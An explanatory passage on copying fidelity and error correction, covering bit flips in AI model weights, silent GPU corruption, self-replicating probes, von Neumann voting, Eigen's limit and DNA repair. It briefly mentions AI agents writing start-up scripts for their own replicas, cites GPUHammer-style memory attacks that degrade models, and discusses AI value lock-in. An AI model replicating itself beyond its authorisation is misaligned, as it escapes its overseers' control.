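Ellery and Eiben give this formula for the fidelity of a genome, but it works just as well for a file of weights. A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 4.32 × 10¹¹ bits.

| Errors per bit, *R* | Average errors per copy, *RL* | Chance that a copy is exact, *F* |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 432 | about 10⁻¹⁸⁸ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.432 | 65% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000432 | 99.96% |

At an error rate that is routine for spacecraft, no copy of a large model would therefore be exact. Even at the desirable rate, copying the model a million times would produce about 432 errors in total. That rate suits a lunar robot with a small program much better than a model of this size.

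A flipped bit does far more damage in some positions than in others. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, and flipping the lowest bit of a weight changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies a typical weight by 2¹²⁸, according to the bfloat16 formula in *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), so a weight of 0.02 would become about 7 × 10³⁶. Of 432 random flips, about 27 would hit that bit, which would probably ruin the model. But a single random flip will most likely go unnoticed, and later copies will inherit it.

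Error-correcting codes greatly reduce error rates with little extra storage. Suppose raw errors occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit and the copy uses the memory code described above, with 8 check bits for every 64 data bits. The decoder corrects any single flip in a 72-bit word, so correction fails only when a word has two or more flips. That would happen in about one copy in 58,000, almost always with exactly two flips, which the decoder would flag. The code therefore removes nearly all of the 432 errors for 12.5% more storage, as long as errors are independent.

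The same arithmetic bears on an old dispute about self-replicating space probes, reviewed in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011). Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no prudent civilisation would build such probes, because a mutant might multiply without limit. Frank Tipler had already conceded the danger but thought good engineering could prevent it. Wiley sides with Tipler and suggests that "a simple checksum might suffice" to keep any mutant from ever operating.

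That is plausible if the only changes are accidental. Exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications. If each probe carried a file as large as the model above, copied with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, about 43 million copies would contain an error. A 32-bit checksum misses roughly one randomly damaged file in 4.3 billion, so the chance of missing any of these would be about 1%. But this assumes that the checksum works in every probe, even though the probes copy the checksum too.

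### Corruption in AI hardware

The calculations above assume that errors are independent and that a code covers the data all the way from the original to the copy. Current AI hardware doesn't fully satisfy either assumption.

Data-centre GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, use error-correcting codes in their memory. These codes protect stored data, but not all of the circuits that do the arithmetic. When a faulty circuit produces a wrong result without reporting an error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Error correction in memory can't catch this, because the memory calculates its check bits from the wrong number, so every later check passes.

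*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 25,000 cases of silent corruption from simulated permanent faults in the logic of a data-centre GPU. About half of the corrupted values were zero. Only 1% were infinities or the special value "not a number", which software can easily screen for. Of the rest, fewer than 40% differed from the correct value by a single bit, whereas studies of ordinary processors had found 72–98%. A code designed for isolated single-bit flips would suit these faults poorly even if it covered the logic circuits.

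Silent corruption is uncommon but no longer negligible on large clusters. It caused six unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3, or 1.4% of the total. Google's Gemini team estimated that it could affect training every week or two. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a more recent training job on about 32,000 GPUs and attributes 37 interruptions, or 5.5%, to a category that combines silent corruption with other numerical problems. Engineers there now look for faulty machines by running identical training steps on different servers and comparing the results. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Meta found about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays. All of these figures exclude undetected corruption.

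Meta (2025) searches its whole fleet for these faults. One of its tools analyses how machines behave in normal use, without taking them out of service for testing, and outperforms test-based methods by 41%.

Plain copying involves little arithmetic, so these rates are more relevant to training than to copying. But if a fault changes the weights during training, every later copy will reproduce the change and still match a hash of the finished model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes the cumulative effect of such faults on finished models as largely unexplored.

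Experiments on small models suggest that the most visible faults aren't always the most harmful. Xia and colleagues injected errors into different parts of the training computation. Some caused a large jump in the model's error score, which later training steps gradually undid. Errors in the part that decides which words the model attends to caused only a small disturbance at first, but the largest difference at the end. Their remedy is to do that calculation twice and compare the results. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that checks for suspicious weight updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. The method worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

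People can also induce memory faults deliberately, which makes memory less secure than its error correction suggests. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports bit flips in the memory of NVIDIA GPUs that cut the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. *GPUThor* (2026) reports between 18,000 and 94,000 flips on four GPU models where the earlier method had produced between 19 and 658. Several flips often fell close together, and the researchers think such clusters can probably defeat error correction. The estimate of one bad copy in 58,000 would not hold under those conditions.

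### Copying from the parent or from a master

If each machine copies its parent, errors that the code fails to correct accumulate. After *g* generations, the chance that a copy is still exact is e^(−*gRL*), where *R* is the rate of uncorrected errors per bit and *L* is the model's length in bits. At a rate of 10⁻¹², the 27-billion-parameter model has a 65% chance of being exact after one generation and about a 1.3% chance after ten. After a thousand generations it contains 432 errors on average, as many as after one generation at a rate of 10⁻⁹.

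If every machine copies a fixed master, no copy inherits another's errors, so the chance stays at 65% however late the copy is made. A good code makes the difference between copying a master and copying a parent much smaller, because each machine can repair its parent's data before passing them on. But repair only delays the accumulation of errors, because later machines preserve any error that gets past the decoder as if it were correct data.

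A master copy also has disadvantages. Somebody has to protect it, every machine needs access to it, and a fault in it spreads to every copy made afterwards, as with a faulty file in a public model library.

Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture goes further by removing the instructions from the replicating machines. Freitas and Merkle describe a central computer that sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry them out as they arrive. A constructor can interpret a command such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left", but it stores no plan of what it is building. They compare this to a cell, where the nucleus sends out genetic messages and millions of ribosomes build proteins from them.

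Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe" because a constructor can't do anything on its own. It also avoids the problem of the copied checker, at least for instructions. A constructor stores no blueprint that could mutate and no program for checking one, so it can't pass on an instruction garbled in transmission as part of a stored plan. Physical faults can still pass from one constructor to the next, and the central computer becomes a single point of failure, since a mistake there would reach every constructor at once.

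Agents that run on proprietary models already work similarly, since the developer keeps the weights and can correct them or withdraw access.

For machines that do carry their own blueprints, guidelines from the Foresight Institute, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, recommend making copying errors fatal by encrypting the blueprint so that any error scrambles it. The encryption method would have to spread each error widely through the decrypted file. With some common methods, a flipped bit in the encrypted file changes only one bit of the decrypted one.

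### How long codes could preserve information

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock in*, rely on error correction to argue that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. Past institutions changed partly because people died and their successors thought differently. An AI system's values could instead be stored as data, with codes to repair small errors and copies in different places to guard against larger losses.

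Suppose a computer stores the 27-billion-parameter model, rereads and repairs it once a day using the memory code above, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping between repairs. A word with two flips, which the decoder can detect but not correct, would appear about once in 160 years. The computer could then fetch that word from a second copy elsewhere. Damage could escape detection only if at least three bits flipped in one word on the same day. That many flips would occur, on average, once in billions of years.

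Random flips would therefore be one of the smaller threats to such an archive. Over those periods, a fault in the repair program is far more likely, and it could damage both copies if both sites run the same program. Somebody also has to supply power and replace the hardware. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for interruption by worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action, but they think a dominant institution with loyal AI systems could prevent most such interference, though they don't claim that anyone will choose to build one.

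Exact storage makes stable values possible but falls well short of guaranteeing them, because it can be unclear what counts as an error. The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* argues that an AI could make its errors as rare as it liked, but adds that for humanlike intelligence the idea of an error is "pretty fuzzy". A code can preserve every bit of an AI's weights without determining how the AI should apply an old goal to a situation its designers never imagined. If the AI also learns, its memory will change too, and a code can't distinguish a useful lesson from gradual corruption of its values.

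Formation Research, a group concerned about harmful regimes becoming permanent, accepts the claim about storage and says nobody has worked on it explicitly since. The group sees the durability as a danger and has considered deliberately introducing random errors into such a system, though it acknowledges that this would probably make the system worse at everything else too.

### Codes and deliberate changes

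A code's guarantee depends on the number of errors, not their cause. If someone deliberately flips one bit of a Hamming codeword, the decoder will repair it as it would an accidental flip. Hamming's list of likely uses included signaling despite jamming, in which an enemy adds noise to the signal.

The guarantee doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite the data freely. The decoder restores the nearest valid codeword, which is the original only if the damage was small. Anyone who wants to replace 1100 with 0010 can calculate the new check bits in a few seconds and store 0101010. All three checks will pass, and if one of those bits later flips by accident, the decoder will restore the forged codeword. Reed-Solomon codes and any number of nested layers have the same weakness, because encoding uses a public rule and no secret. Creating a digital signature requires a secret key, so someone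 without that key can't produce a valid signature for altered data.

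## Error thresholds when the checker is itself unreliable

Every error-correcting code relies on a decoder, and a decoder can fail. Adding a second decoder to check the first leads to the same regress as with hash-checking programs, where each checker seems to need another. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on a personal website, traces this regress through several fields. In measurement, for example, a gauge is calibrated against a standard, which itself needs a better standard.

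An unreliable corrector can hold errors down indefinitely, provided that it removes them faster than it adds them. A system therefore doesn't need a perfect part to avoid eventually going wrong, although the regress seems to imply that it does. Holding errors down usually requires some error rate to be below a threshold. Mathematicians and biologists have found several such thresholds, which rest on quite different assumptions.

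### Voting with unreliable voters

The earliest answer is in von Neumann's lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956). Von Neumann began with a component that stores one bit by repeating its last output. If it fails 1% of the time, it has a 57% chance of holding the right bit after 100 cycles, and eventually its output is no better than a coin toss.

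His remedy was to run three identical machines on the same input and send their outputs to a voter, which passes on any output that at least two of them share. If each machine's output is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³.

The voter is also unreliable, and with probability ε it outputs the opposite of what it should. The result is wrong if the voter works and the majority is wrong, or if the voter fails and the majority is right. Adding these two cases gives the output error:

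η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Three such outputs can go into another voter, and so on. The table shows the error rate over several rounds, starting from machines that are wrong 10% of the time.

| Rounds of voting | Error if voters fail 1% of the time | Error if voters fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 1.06% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 1.03% | 33.7% |

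With the better voters, the error settles at about 0.0103, or roughly ε + 3ε², where ε is the voter's 1% failure rate. It would rise to the same level if the machines started out perfect. More rounds can't push it below 1%, because the last component to act is always a single voter that fails 1% of the time. With the worse voters, voting makes the machines useless because the error climbs towards 50%.

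A majority vote among three inputs can improve on them only if the voter's own probability of failure, ε, is below 1/6. If each input is wrong 49% of the time, a perfect vote raises the margin over a coin toss from 1 percentage point to about 1.5. A voter that fails with probability ε then multiplies that margin by 1 − 2ε. The final margin is larger than the original only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) > 1, which requires ε < 1/6.

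That is the most favourable case, in which all three inputs should carry the same message. In a general circuit, some components combine different messages, where the errors add up instead of cancelling. Von Neumann's construction for such circuits needed ε below 0.73% and roughly tripled the number of components for every extra step in the calculation. A calculation 160 steps deep would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, which he noted was somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

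### Getting below the voter's own error rate

Von Neumann found a method that uses fewer components and also lets the error rate fall below ε. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same message. If at least 93% of them are on, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% are on, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

Each operation leaves some wires wrong, so the bundle then passes through what he called a restoring organ, which shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups to bring the bundle closer to unanimity. In a version that votes on wires in threes, perfect voters would cut the share of wrong wires from 21% to about 12% in one pass. The voters aren't perfect, but a failed voter spoils only one wire among thousands, so no single component determines the message.

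In the version of his scheme that von Neumann analysed most fully, components had to fail less than 1.07% of the time. With a failure rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion. To run for eight hours between errors, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. He considered this impractical for the technology of the time, though perhaps not for nerve cells.

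This solves the regress for calculations but requires extra hardware. However, a checker must ultimately accept or reject each copy. If a single switch carries out that decision, the checker's error rate again cannot fall below the switch's own failure rate.

Von Neumann also assumed that components fail independently and with the same probability every time, which he called unrealistic. He warned that one mistake can cause a machine to keep making mistakes. In one of his examples, a component that should fire at every other moment misses once, then keeps firing at the wrong moments until another mistake corrects its timing. Shuffling the wires keeps errors from returning to where they started, but it doesn't help with a fault that every voter shares.

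*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* cites 2005 work by Sterpone and Violante on a type of chip whose memory contents set its wiring. Even with three copies of a circuit and a voter on the chip, up to 13% of radiation-induced bit flips could escape the protection, because a flip in that memory can alter the wiring itself. A copied checker carries a similar risk, because voters built from one faulty design will fail on the same inputs, however many there are. A vote among similar language models has the same weakness.

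### Automata that repair their own repair system

Noise in von Neumann's circuits can change the signals but not the layout. His self-reproducing machine was a pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of identical cells that all use one rule to update their states from those of their neighbours. The machine's instructions and working parts were all cell states, so noise could change any of them. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) describes the machine as very unstable under such noise.

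Stored information decays everywhere, so a machine has to maintain it actively (Gács, 1986). Gács's *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* explains that running two computers and comparing them now and then isn't enough for a large machine, because both will probably develop faults between comparisons. Every part of the machine has to help correct errors.

On a flat grid, a simple rule is enough to preserve one bit. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) describes Toom's rule, in which each cell takes the majority state among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. Suppose every cell should be 0 and noise has created an island of 1s. The rule erodes the island from the north-east, and the island shrinks at a steady speed whatever its size. A symmetric vote that also includes the southern and western neighbours works less well, because a large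 enough island will grow if the noise favours 1s even slightly. Simulations suggest that Toom's rule can tolerate fault rates of up to about 6%.

A single row of cells is much harder to protect. A cell at the edge of an island of errors has 0s on one side and 1s on the other, and nothing nearby indicates which side is wrong. In 1986, Gács disproved the conjecture that every noisy one-dimensional automaton eventually loses even a single stored bit.

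He grouped the cells into blocks, each of which simulates one cell of a second automaton. The cells of the second automaton also form blocks, which simulate a third, and so on. Each level corrects isolated faults, so damage reaches the next level only if at least two faults occur close together. A fault rate of ε therefore becomes roughly ε² one level up. Leaving constants aside, a rate of one in a thousand becomes one in a million, then one in a trillion.

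The blocks exist only as states of cells, so noise damages them as easily as it damages the data. The cells therefore have to keep repairing the block structure that corrects errors. This construction is the closest mathematical counterpart to a copied checker that survives its own errors.

But Gács assumed that a fault can change a cell's state, never its update rule. The rule is therefore the root of trust. In a computer, it corresponds roughly to the processor's circuits, while the blocks correspond to software. The result gives good reason to think that software can maintain itself against temporary errors. It doesn't cover a circuit that has failed permanently, or a machine that builds its offspring's circuits badly.

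The construction is also extremely complicated. Gács wrote in 2023 that finding a simpler one for a single row was still an open challenge. *Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (Dünnweber, Styliaris and Trivedi, 2026) applies his idea of self-simulation to quantum computers, which normally depend on an outside controller to schedule their error correction. In this design, each site stores a record of its position in the schedule. Noise can corrupt these records too, so the sites correct them with a version of Toom's vote.

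Dünnweber and colleagues prove that the system has a noise threshold above zero. Below this threshold, the system retains stored information for a time that grows exponentially with its size, though any finite version eventually loses it. The update rule is again fixed in advance.

### Eigen's limit on length

These machines correct errors in place. A line of copies can also stay close to the original without correction if faulty copies reproduce less. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the copying error rate above which this fails.

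Let μ be the probability of an error in each unit of a sequence each time it is copied, and let *L* be the number of units. A share e^(−μ*L*) of the copies is then exact. Let σ be the original's advantage, meaning how many times as fast it reproduces as the average variant. The original keeps its place in the population only if its exact copies alone outnumber the copies of an average variant, so σ × e^(−μ*L*) must be greater than 1. Rearranging gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

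*L*_max ≈ ln σ / μ

With an advantage of 2 and one error per 1,000 units, the limit is about 693 units. Raising the advantage tenfold, to 20, raises the limit to only about 3,000, while cutting the error rate tenfold raises it to about 6,930. In a sequence longer than the limit, errors accumulate until no version dominates, which biologists call an error catastrophe. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* gives this as the reason RNA viruses, which copy themselves inaccurately, have small genomes.

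A checker that repairs copies lowers the error rate μ, but if it is part of the sequence it also increases the length *L*. A checker that adds 10% to the length and removes 90% of the errors is worth including, but it may be unable to evolve in the first place. If the limit without a checker is 693 units and the smallest workable checker takes 1,000, the line can't maintain a sequence long enough to contain one. This problem is known as Eigen's paradox. An engineer can avoid it by installing the checker at the start, but if the sequence then grows past the 693-unit limit, a line that loses its checker will begin to degenerate.

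For the 27-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, an advantage of 2 would require an error rate below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹² per bit. The true limit is even lower, because most single-bit errors in a model's weights have no noticeable effect, so exact copies have no advantage over copies with those errors. Selection preserves only what a copy needs to make more copies, which may not include a working checker.

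The essay also applies the formula to a self-replicating space probe with 10,000 components and 100 specifications for each, or a million in all. With an advantage of 2, fewer than about 7 in 10 million specifications could go wrong per generation. The essay justifies the 2 by saying that a working probe produces an offspring and a broken one produces none, but that would make the advantage infinite. The same limit does follow if each probe makes two offspring and any error is fatal, because more than half of the offspring must then work for the line to keep growing.

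### Ribosomes that build ribosomes

Eigen's limit concerns errors in the stored sequence. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel pointed out that a cell's machinery could fail even if the sequence stayed perfect. Kowald's *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) explains the problem clearly.

Cells build proteins with structures called ribosomes, which follow instructions transcribed from DNA. Ribosomes are partly made of protein, so they also build parts of new ribosomes, and they occasionally make mistakes. A ribosome that contains a mistake may be less accurate than the one that built it, and may then build one that is less accurate still.

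A simplified calculation shows the two possible outcomes. Suppose that each generation's error rate is a fixed amount *a*, which even perfect machinery would produce, plus *b* times the error rate of the previous generation:

*e*_next = *a* + *b* × *e*

If *a* is 1 in 10,000 and *b* is 0.5, the error rate settles at 2 in 10,000. If *b* is 1.2, the error rate passes 50% within 40 generations. The threshold is at *b* = 1, where each inherited error causes one new error on average. More detailed models from the 1970s produced the same two outcomes, and living cells normally operate below the threshold.

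As with von Neumann's threshold, the error on the safe side settles at a low level without disappearing, and on the other side it grows until the machinery stops working. But checking the DNA would reveal nothing wrong in either case.

An AI agent that writes the start-up scripts for its replicas is similar to a ribosome, since a badly configured agent may configure the next one worse. The Palisade runs don't show whether such faults grow or die out.

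### Kowald's deteriorating probes

Kowald, who worked on ageing at Newcastle University, used Orgel's problem to explain why astronomers have found no alien probes. Self-replicating probes could in principle reach every star in the galaxy within a few million years, so it is puzzling that none seem to be here. NASA's Dawn spacecraft had recently found no sign of a probe at Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt and a plausible place for one to mine materials.

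In his model, a probe's condition after *n* generations is

*S*(*n*) = *q*^*n*

where *q* is the share of function that survives each replication. Kowald set *q* at 0.95, a 5% loss each time, and assumed that replication becomes impossible once *S* falls to 0.1. Since 0.95⁴⁴ is about 0.105 and 0.95⁴⁵ is about 0.099, the line ends after 45 generations.

It slows down long before that, because a worn-out probe takes longer to build the next one. Replication takes about 500 years at first and would take roughly 91,000 years by generation 44. If stars are 5 light years apart and probes travel at 1% of the speed of light, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, need another 114,000 years for the next 100, and never get beyond 225 light years.

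The model illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it. Any *q* below 1 eventually leads to collapse, so the formula rules out the stable outcome that cells achieve. The distance also depends heavily on *q*. If each replication lost 1% instead of 5%, the line would last 230 generations and could reach more than 1,000 light years. Kowald calls it a toy model and concedes that a sufficiently accurate probe would avoid the catastrophe, as cells do.

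The argument therefore depends on what designers would choose to build. Kowald points out that quality checkpoints are machines the probe has to build. Stricter checks also reject more parts. A designer who accepts lower accuracy gets a smaller, simpler probe that replicates faster, at least until accuracy is so low that the probe barely works.

Few designers would have a reason to make copying more accurate. Even without errors, probes would take about 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, and Kowald guesses that intelligent beings live for a few thousand years at most. Designers would want results from nearby stars within their lifetimes and would care little whether the hundredth generation of probes still worked. Kowald concludes that sensible designers would always choose an accuracy so low that the line of probes eventually collapses.

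That is a believable account of many engineering projects, but "always" is too strong. To explain the absence of probes, the argument has to hold for every civilisation that could build them, because a single one that chose better checks could fill the galaxy with probes. Kowald also assumes that the fastest design falls on the side of the threshold where errors accumulate. He supports this with a sketched curve but doesn't estimate where the threshold lies.

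Skimping on checks is also less tempting for software, because hashing a large file takes minutes and needs no new hardware. Tests of behaviour are more tempting to skimp on, since they can take much longer and may never cover everything that matters.

### Faults that a blueprint check cannot see

Ellery (2025), who also co-wrote the proposal for lunar machines, rejects Kowald's explanation in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*. He argues that layers of error-correcting codes and a cap on the number of generations would stop probes from mutating, and that this "genetic integrity" also eliminates the error catastrophe.

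Error-correcting codes can protect the stored blueprint. A cap on generations is less helpful because it ends the line before errors do, which makes the probes safer but does not help them spread further. More importantly, the errors in Kowald's catastrophe occur in cutting, welding, weighing and assembling. He says it happens "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers, so no code applied to the instructions can detect these errors.

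Others had described such faults much earlier, including the robot arm that passes on its own miscalibration. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix, a writer on nanotechnology, who called them "physical mutation". In the same survey, Yudkowsky compares them to prions, imagining a defect that doesn't break a lever arm but reliably reappears in every arm made with its help. A defect that broke the arm would end the line, so only defects that leave the machine working can spread.

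The machine's measuring instruments can also carry this kind of fault. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* describes a parent probe whose length sensor reads 1% high. If the parent uses that sensor to calibrate its offspring's, the offspring inherits the error and makes parts of the wrong size but reports them as correct. (The essay says the parts would be too large, but a sensor that reads high would make them too small.) If each generation added another 0.1% in the same direction, the error would reach about 10% after 100 generations, even though every part had passed inspection.

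The essay's solution is to calibrate instruments against things fixed by physics, such as the wavelengths of light atoms emit or the spacing of atoms in a crystal. These references aren't copied, so they can't drift from one generation to the next. In the formula for ribosomes, this calibration lowers *b*, the share of a parent's error that passes to its offspring. With perfect calibration, *b* would be 0, and the error would stay at 0.1% instead of adding up.

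In practice *b* is unlikely to reach 0, because the parent still builds the instrument that reads the reference. A badly made instrument might lock on to the wrong wavelength and build others that do the same. But *b* only has to stay below 1, which is much easier than reaching 0.

Ellery does mention this remedy directly after the claim about coding, writing that precision measurement and calibration may maintain manufacturing quality and citing a popular history of precision engineering. This answers Kowald better than coding does, but it is much less certain. Engineers can calculate how many errors a code will miss, but to calculate a comparable figure for a factory that builds factories, they would need to know how each machine's faults affect the next.

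Testing finished parts also helps. Merkle proposed a scheme in 1997 in which small parts are assembled into larger modules in stages, with a test at each stage. According to the essay, the scheme can tolerate failure rates of 0.1% or more among the modules, as long as the tests find the bad ones before the next stage. However, a test that uses the parent's faulty gauge will pass the faulty part. Running the finished machine will reveal a defect that stops it from working, but a machine that works normally and builds slightly worse machines may pass every test until one of its descendants fails.

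## DNA proofreading and repair, whose machinery is encoded in DNA

When a cell divides, it copies the genes for its repair enzymes along with the rest of its DNA, so the checker is copied too. A mistake in one of those genes can leave the cell's descendants with a worse checker, yet this arrangement has lasted for billions of years.

DNA has two strands, each a long sequence of chemical units called bases, of which there are four types, A, C, G and T. A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so each strand determines the other. When a cell copies its DNA, the strands separate and enzymes called polymerases build a new partner for each, one base at a time. Each resulting molecule has one old strand, which served as the template, and one new strand.

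### Selection, proofreading and mismatch repair

If a polymerase chose bases only by how strongly they attract each other, about 1 in 100 would be wrong, according to *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing*. Shape makes the choice much more accurate, because the correct pairs are all nearly the same size and shape and fit into a pocket in the enzyme, while wrong pairs generally don't. *Significant contribution of the 3′→5′ exonuclease activity to the high fidelity* found that polymerase ε, one of the two enzymes that copy most human DNA, attached correct bases between 48 and 30,000 times as fast as wrong ones. For polymerases in general, *Fidelity of DNA replication* (Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk, 2018) puts the error rate at one in 10,000 to 100,000 bases.

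Most of the polymerases that copy whole genomes can also remove a base they have just added. A wrong base at the end of the new strand slows the addition of the next one. During the delay, the end of the strand can peel away from the template and move a few nanometres to the enzyme's exonuclease site, which cuts off the last base. The strand then returns to the first site and copying resumes. In a simulation based on measured rates for the polymerase of the virus T7, *Substrate specificity and proposed structure of the proofreading complex* found that this process removes about 99.5% of mismatches before the enzyme adds another base. Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk estimate that proofreading improves accuracy 100- to 1,000-fold.

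Mismatch repair corrects errors that remain after the polymerase has moved on. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the protein MutS binds to the mismatched pair. A second protein, MutL, joins it and activates a third, MutH, which cuts the new strand. Other enzymes remove the stretch containing the error, and a polymerase fills the gap. This makes copying a further 20 to 1,000 times more accurate, according to *Escherichia coli Frameshift Mutation Rate Depends on the Chromosomal Context*.

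A human cell copies about 12.8 billion bases before it divides. *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* gives typical figures for each stage, which multiply as follows:

| Stage | Improvement | Error rate per base | Errors per cell division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base selection | – | 1 in 100,000 | 128,000 |
| Proofreading | 100-fold | 1 in 10 million | 1,280 |
| Mismatch repair | 1,000-fold | 1 in 10 billion | about 1.3 |

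The last rate matches the one biologists observe in human cells. It is impressive for a chemical process but poor by computing standards. At one wrong bit in 10 billion, each copy of the 27-billion-parameter model discussed earlier would contain about 43 errors.

### Which strand is the original?

If the polymerase puts a C opposite an A, the mismatch shows that one of the two bases is wrong, but not which one. Replacing the C with a T restores the original sequence, while replacing the A with a G produces a matched pair and a permanent mutation. The same limitation applies to error-correcting codes, where two copies of a bit are enough to detect an error but not to correct it.

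A cell that guessed which strand to repair at a mismatch would produce, on average, the same number of mutants as a cell that made no repair. If the cell left the mismatch alone, each strand would serve as a template in the next round of copying, giving one correct molecule and one mutant. If it repaired a randomly chosen strand, both molecules would be correct half the time and both would be mutants the other half.

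In *E. coli*, an enzyme attaches a small chemical tag, a methyl group, to the A wherever the sequence GATC occurs. A newly copied strand briefly lacks these tags, which distinguishes it from the older strand, and the enzyme MutH cuts only the untagged strand. The nearest usable GATC may be thousands of bases from the mismatch, according to *Action-At-A-Distance in DNA Mismatch Repair*.

Once both strands have tags, the tags no longer show which strand is older. Bacteria that make too much of the tagging enzyme have more mutations, because there is less time for repair. Repair is normally quick enough. *Real-time monitoring of replication errors' fate* followed individual *E. coli* cells under a microscope and found that repair usually took less than a minute and left about 1% of errors uncorrected.

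Animals, plants and fungi identify the new strand by its breaks instead. Their polymerases build one of the two new strands in short pieces, leaving breaks until another enzyme joins the pieces. The cell loads a ring-shaped protein, PCNA, onto the DNA at these breaks. The ring always faces the same way, so its orientation indicates which strand is new, and the repair proteins cut that strand.

This record is temporary too, because the cell later removes the rings. Kawasoe, Tsurimoto and colleagues (2016), in *MutSα maintains the mismatch repair capability by inhibiting PCNA unloading*, found that the protein complex that binds to mismatches also keeps the rings in place, which gives repair more time. *Fluorescent reporter assay reveals ribonucleotides promote mismatch correction in vivo* (2026) reports that building blocks of RNA, which polymerases sometimes put into DNA by mistake, help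 living cells correct mismatches, possibly because cells cut the new strand to remove these building blocks.

### Kinetic proofreading and its cost

John Hopfield in 1974 and Jacques Ninio in 1975 independently explained how enzymes can be more accurate than the difference in binding energy between correct and incorrect substrates seems to allow. The mechanism, which Hopfield named kinetic proofreading, applies to DNA copying and protein synthesis.

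Suppose an enzyme binds a right and a wrong molecule equally often, but the wrong one falls off 100 times as fast. If the enzyme and the molecules settle into equilibrium, the share of wrong molecules on the enzyme is about

*f* = e^(−Δ*E*/*kT*)

where Δ*E* is the difference in binding energy, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Here *f* is 1 in 100. Adding more stages of binding makes no difference at equilibrium, because molecules can enter and leave each stage in both directions and the ratio stays the same.

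The solution is to use energy to drive a step that runs in only one direction. A molecule that falls off after this step has to start over, so a wrong molecule must stay bound through two separate tests. The error rate falls to *f*², or 1 in 10,000. With *n* such steps, it can fall as low as *f*^(*n*+1).

Right molecules sometimes fall off too, which wastes the energy spent on them. Let *r* be the rate at which right molecules fall off, 100*r* the rate for wrong ones, and *v* the rate at which either kind moves on to the next stage. A right molecule passes with probability *v*/(*v* + *r*) and a wrong one with probability *v*/(*v* + 100*r*).

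| Rate of moving on, *v* | Right molecules that pass | Wrong molecules that pass | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10*r* | 91% | 9.1% | 10-fold |
| *r* | 50% | 1% | about 50-fold |
| *r*/10 | 9% | 0.1% | about 91-fold |

An enzyme can therefore get close to the full 100-fold improvement only by discarding most of the right molecules. DNA polymerase avoids much of this waste because a mismatch also slows the next step, so wrong bases have longer to come off than right ones. Mismatch repair wastes much more per error, because removing one wrong base can mean replacing a thousand others.

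Kinetic proofreading improves the accuracy of an imperfect test by repeating it. This works because random molecular motion makes each attempt a fresh trial. Repeated software checks usually aren't fresh trials, so a faulty hash program run twice on the same file will give the same wrong answer both times.

### Bacteria and yeast with broken repair genes

Biologists call organisms with unusually high mutation rates mutators. *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli* (Jago, Green and colleagues, 2026) pooled 32 experiments in which researchers grew separate lines of *E. coli* for many generations and then sequenced their DNA. Lines without mismatch repair mutated about 120 times as fast as normal, and lines without proofreading about 4,000 times as fast.

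If proofreading and mismatch repair were independent, losing both would multiply the mutation rate by 480,000. *The Spectrum of Replication Errors in the Absence of Error Correction* (Niccum et al., 2018) found that removing mismatch repair from bacteria that already lacked proofreading increased mutation only another 1.5-fold, to about 6,000 times the normal rate. Without proofreading, so many errors reach mismatch repair that they partly overwhelm it. The 4,000-fold increase from losing proofreading therefore includes the effect of weakened mismatch repair. Comparing bacteria that lack both systems with those that lack only mismatch repair gives a better estimate of proofreading's own contribution, about 50-fold.

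The simple formula for copied checkers leaves out this kind of common-cause failure. The failure of one check has made the next one much less effective, even though the genes for mismatch repair are undamaged.

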